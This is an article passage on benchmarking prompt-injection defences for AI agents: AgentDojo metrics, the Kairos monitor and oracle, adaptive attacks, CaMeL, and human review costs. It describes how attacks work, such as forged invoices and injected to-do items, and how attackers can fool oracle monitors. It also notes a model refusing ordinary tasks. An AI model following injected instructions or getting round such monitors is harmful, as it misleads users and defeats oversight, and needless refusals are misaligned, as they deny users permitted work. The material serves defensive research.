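The €15 that the company loses on each needless check is an invented figure. Researchers measure how much caution hinders real language models by giving them simulated work, attacking them, and counting the tasks they finish and the attacks that succeed.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments, each with user tasks and attacker goals. In the banking environment, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker wants it to send money to another account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 629 cases in the original version. In each case, the attacker's text is in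 something the agent reads while doing the user's task.

The benchmark produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attacker's text. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted. Software calculates these by inspecting the environment afterwards, for example by checking whether the attacker's account received a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

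The attack figure covers hijacked actions much better than false verdicts. If an attacker persuades the agent that a forged invoice is genuine, the deception counts only if it leads to one of the listed goals. Utility under attack can include tasks that even a perfect defence could not complete. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the attacker's text replaces the details of the bill the agent has to pay.

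### Release, refuse or defer

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that stands between an agent and the outside world. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and every file change or network request has to pass the monitor, whether it comes from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. The monitor handles each action as follows:

1. If a rule in a fixed policy forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
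2. Otherwise, the monitor checks whether the values that steer the action, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. It also checks whether any sensitive data may go to that destination. If both checks pass, it releases the action.
3. If either check fails, the monitor defers the action. It makes a file change in a copy that only the agent sees, or holds a request and gives the agent a stand-in reply, and the agent carries on.
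4. Before a held action takes effect, an oracle decides whether to release or refuse it.
5. If the oracle refuses, the monitor discards the action and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task.

The oracle in the tests is a language model without tools. It receives the user's request, the deferred actions, the origin of each value and the untrusted text behind them, which an attacker can use to try to influence its decisions. But it decides only whether to release the deferred actions, and it can't release anything the policy has refused.

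To trace a value, the monitor checks whether it matches a value from a trusted source exactly, apart from capitals and spaces. The monitor allows a payment if the user's request contains the account number, but defers it if the number appears only in an emailed invoice.

Deferring a decision can bring new evidence. In one of Hempel and colleagues' examples, an online guide tells a programming agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves its work to a code repository. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the monitor would have to guess whether this one is hostile if it had to decide immediately. Instead, it holds the installation while the agent continues. When the program first runs, it tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks this, and the oracle then discards the program.

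Some actions can't be postponed. For example, if the agent needs the real reply to a web request before it can continue, the oracle has to decide on the request before the monitor sends it.

### About half of the utility comes from the oracle

Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with several other defences on AgentDojo. The detector in the table is a classifier that checks text for injected instructions before the agent reads it. Progent restricts the agent's tools with a policy that a language model derives from the user's request. The agent and Kairos's oracle both ran on GPT-4.1.

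| Arrangement | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Detector | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| Progent | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| Kairos, refusing everything deferred | 42.7% | 34.7% | about the same as with the oracle |
| Kairos with the oracle | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

Refusing every action deferred to the oracle halved benign utility without a measurable gain in security. The policy stops most attacks by itself, because an attacker usually has to introduce a value, such as an account number, that no trusted source contains. The oracle then releases legitimate actions that fail the same check. On ordinary tasks, the policy released 83% of actions directly, and the oracle released all but one of the others.

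The agent also completed more tasks under attack with Kairos than without a defense. An agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas Kairos blocks the action and reminds the agent to continue the user's task. Results were similar with two open-weight models as the agent.

Hempel and colleagues ran each arrangement only once. *Indirect Prompt Injections* offers a rough guide to how much such figures can vary, reporting a spread of about 2.6 points in utility under attack overall and 6.8 points in the travel environment for an undefended GPT-4o agent. Kairos's 2.4-point lead over the undefended agent in benign utility could therefore be chance, but the 42-point gap between its two versions is too large to be chance.

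The security result is less certain. The percentages for the separate environments correspond to 14 successful attacks in 629 cases, three in Slack and eleven in travel. With so few successes, a single run could easily miss a difference of one or two percentage points. The attack was also a fixed message telling the agent to do something else first, and it was not written to persuade the oracle.

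A smaller oracle seemed to reduce utility more than security. Hempel and colleagues tried nine combinations of agent and oracle from the Qwen3.5 family in the banking environment, and attacks succeeded at most 2.1% of the time with any combination. Replacing a 27-billion-parameter oracle with a 9-billion-parameter one lowered benign utility by about 12.5 percentage points for two of the three agents and raised it by about six for the third. But banking has only 16 user tasks, so 12.5 points is two tasks.

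Deferral reduces utility more in longer, less predictable tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, an agent with the Kairos defense completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often need the real result of an earlier one, which a stand-in reply can't supply.

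### When the attacker adapts

A defence can do well against a fixed attack by recognising its wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark in which a language model rewrites the injection for each defence. In each of six rounds, the model tries a version on the defended agent, learns only how often that version succeeded, and revises it.

Ma and colleagues tested ten published defences on five main target models and found that testing with fixed attacks often makes defences look much more effective than they are. One filter, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28% of the adapted attacks. Such filters look for text that reads like an instruction, but the adapted text can look like an ordinary bill with a different payee. The two strictest filters also cut performance when there was no attack by a quarter to a half,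 because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

Defences that restrict actions did better. Against adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini, Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 8.8% with Kairos. Ma and colleagues reported rates of 52.4% without a defence, 15.4% with the detector and 7.7% with Progent. Kairos kept benign utility at 65.3%, compared with 66.7% for the undefended agent.

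The attacks that still beat Kairos were on tasks in which the user had told the agent to do what a document said. For example, if a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an attacker can add an item, and the oracle may mistake it for the user's request. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in other defences. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the document, and 17% of the time when the request specified everything. The 54% figure comes from only four user tasks, but it fits what Garby and colleagues found when a user asked their banking agent to pay whatever a file said.

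A real attacker might do better than 8.8%. Going from six rounds to twelve raised attack success against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%, so more of the same search adds little. But Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers who knew the defence and had more computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

An oracle that reads the attacker's text can be attacked through that text, however well it performs in tests. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that when a model decides whether to protect data by reading a conversation the attacker controls, the attacker can target the safeguard itself. They tested a prompt that made an agent check identity and consent before disclosing private information. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items, but three new ones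 extracted 44% to 76% without injecting any commands. One disguised the request as ordinary shared work, so the agent didn't recognise it as a request for private information.

The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, moves the check outside the conversation. Software intercepts everything the agent writes or shares and, where necessary, uses a separate model to check only whether that content reveals a protected record. This reduced leakage to between 0% and 3.3%. Benign utility was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Kairos's oracle has a harder task because it must judge whether the user would want the action.

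### What a successful attack has to cost

Hempel and colleagues rank defences by a combined score, benign utility × (1 − attack success rate). The formula sets the trade-off between the two without accounting for how harmful or how rare attacks are. Near Kairos's results, a one-point rise in attack success lowers the score about as much as a 0.9-point drop in utility. The undefended agent scores higher (43.8) than CaMeL (37.9), although attacks succeeded almost half the time against the undefended agent and almost never against CaMeL.

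A company can use its own exchange rate instead. Let a be the share of tasks that somebody attacks, V the value of a completed task and L the cost of a successful attack. With benign utility U, utility under attack W and attack success rate S, an average task is worth

(1 − a)UV + a(WV − SL).

Suppose that attackers target 1% of tasks and that the oracle raises the attack success rate by one percentage point, an increase the test could have missed. Using the oracle then gains about 0.42V from completed tasks and loses 0.01 × 0.01 × L to successful attacks. The gain and the loss are equal when L is about 4,200 times V.

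The adaptive test suggests a more pessimistic assumption. If the oracle were responsible for all 8.8 points of attack success, and the gain in utility were the same, the break-even cost would be much lower:

| Share of tasks attacked | Oracle adds 1 point | Oracle adds 8.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,200 × V | 480 × V |
| 10% | 420 × V | 47 × V |

For the accounts agent, a completed task saves €15 and a forged invoice costs €6,000, a ratio of 400. An oracle like this one would be worth using in three of the four cases, though only barely in two of them. For a €60,000 invoice, the ratio is 4,000, and the oracle would be worth using only in the most favourable case. The share of attacks will also rise if forgers find that the oracle can be persuaded.

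The same calculation gives a fairer comparison with CaMeL. If attackers target 1% of tasks, the figures in the first table imply that CaMeL is better than no defence when the loss from a successful attack is more than about 95 times the value of a task, and better than Kairos when it is more than about 1,900 times. A stricter defence can therefore be right for large payments even if the agent fails at most of its tasks, provided that people can do the tasks it doesn't complete.

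### Why CaMeL's cost varies so much

CaMeL adds tags to Willison's two-model design to catch false data from the quarantined model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address.

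Like the labels in FIDES, the tags record where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks them before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as short Python functions that receive the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and allow or deny the call. The address from the notes has an untrusted source, so CaMeL sends the document only if the address is already known or the user approves it.

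CaMeL makes an agent less useful because its policies block some legitimate actions and because the agent must write its whole plan before it sees any data. If a file refers to a second file, an ordinary agent can open the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that.

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), CaMeL's developers first reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. The revised CaMeL paper reports 77%, seven points below the 84% for an undefended agent, whereas Hempel and colleagues' figures imply a gap of about 45 points.

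How CaMeL is run can affect the result. Hempel and colleagues enforced the policies with nobody available to approve a blocked action, so every block could become a failure. They also used GPT-4.1 to write the plans, whose quality depends heavily on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran CaMeL without policies and found that most failures came from having to settle the plan in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

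Test results also depend on how well the tools are documented. A CaMeL agent has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* had to add them, as CaMeL's developers had done. A test without them would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

CaMeL does badly on utility in other independent tests too. Ma and colleagues found that it was the most effective defence overall but reduced benign utility the most on four of five models. They also report that other researchers measured its attack success rate and utility at zero on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. An agent that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the utility figure.

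CaMeL also uses more computation. Hempel and colleagues cite its developers' estimate that it reads and writes almost three times as much text as an ordinary agent, while Kairos added 18% on ordinary tasks and 34% under attack. *ToolFence* (2026) tested CaMeL with one model in both roles and found it much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

Running CaMeL in every agent does not secure a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, one agent summarises text from a database and puts the summary into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treats these instructions as its user's, so an injection in the database can take control of that agent. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. Every attack that still succeeded had crossed between agents in this way,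 and passing untrusted values through a separate channel stopped them all. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channel lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

### How often do injections work on current models?

The undefended agent's 47% belongs to GPT-4.1, and newer models resist the same kind of attack far better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives these attack success rates for undefended agents in 949 cases:

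| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may also have been unable to complete the attackers' tasks. Claude Fable 5 often refused ordinary tasks with no attack present, perhaps because it recognised a benchmark about prompt injection. Those refusals are also a cost of caution, and the company can't adjust them because they arise inside the model.

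Shim and colleagues report that OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. That ratio doesn't show how often the attacks still work.

These results do not show that current models are safe from attackers who adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* cites a large public competition in 2026 in which people successfully attacked every leading model tested. Staff at CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but new attacks that the staff wrote for it succeeded much more often than the older ones.

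The newer figures have mixed implications for Kairos. If an undefended agent already resists nearly all fixed attacks, a monitor has little left to prevent in a test like AgentDojo. But a better model might also make a better oracle. Hempel and colleagues' adaptive test used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the oracle, so it doesn't show how a current model would do in either role.

### Asking a person

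Kairos can also send deferred actions to a person. Hempel and colleagues tested every defence without human help, so their figures don't measure how much utility human reviewers would restore or how many attacks they would approve.

The number of requests is one concern. The policy left 17% of actions on ordinary tasks undecided, so a person overseeing 100 such actions a day would get 17 requests. If the oracle's decisions are representative, almost all of these requests should be approved. That encourages users to approve requests carelessly, as Willison expected. He mentions that even a security researcher fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

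Tallam and Miller suggest asking people for approval less often. They would let software approve read-only actions after a basic check and ask for a quick confirmation before changes to the user's own files. Emails, payments and other irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. This should leave people more attention for the requests that matter, but Tallam and Miller don't test it with real reviewers.

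The timing of a request matters too. Suppose a security team requires an agent to get a person's approval before disconnecting a computer from the network, but the agent's plan leaves out the request for approval. CaMeL would detect this only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before anything runs and sends it back to the model for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

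The quality of the review determines how often the company should use it. Suppose the accounts agent can pay an invoice, send it to staff, or return it unpaid without a check. Returning a genuine invoice costs €100 in late fees and apologies but saves €15 of staff time. If q is again the probability that the invoice is forged, the best choice is:

| Share of forgeries that staff approve | Pay if q is below | Send to staff if q is between | Return if q is above |
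|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% and 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 0.28% and 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% and 2.7% | 2.7% |

If reviewers catch every forgery, the company should send them almost every doubtful invoice. If they miss half of the forgeries, review is worthwhile only for a narrow range of invoices, and the company should return many it would otherwise have sent to them. At a miss rate of about 85%, review is never the best choice. The company can estimate the rate by planting forgeries among the invoices that reviewers check, just as it would to test a model.
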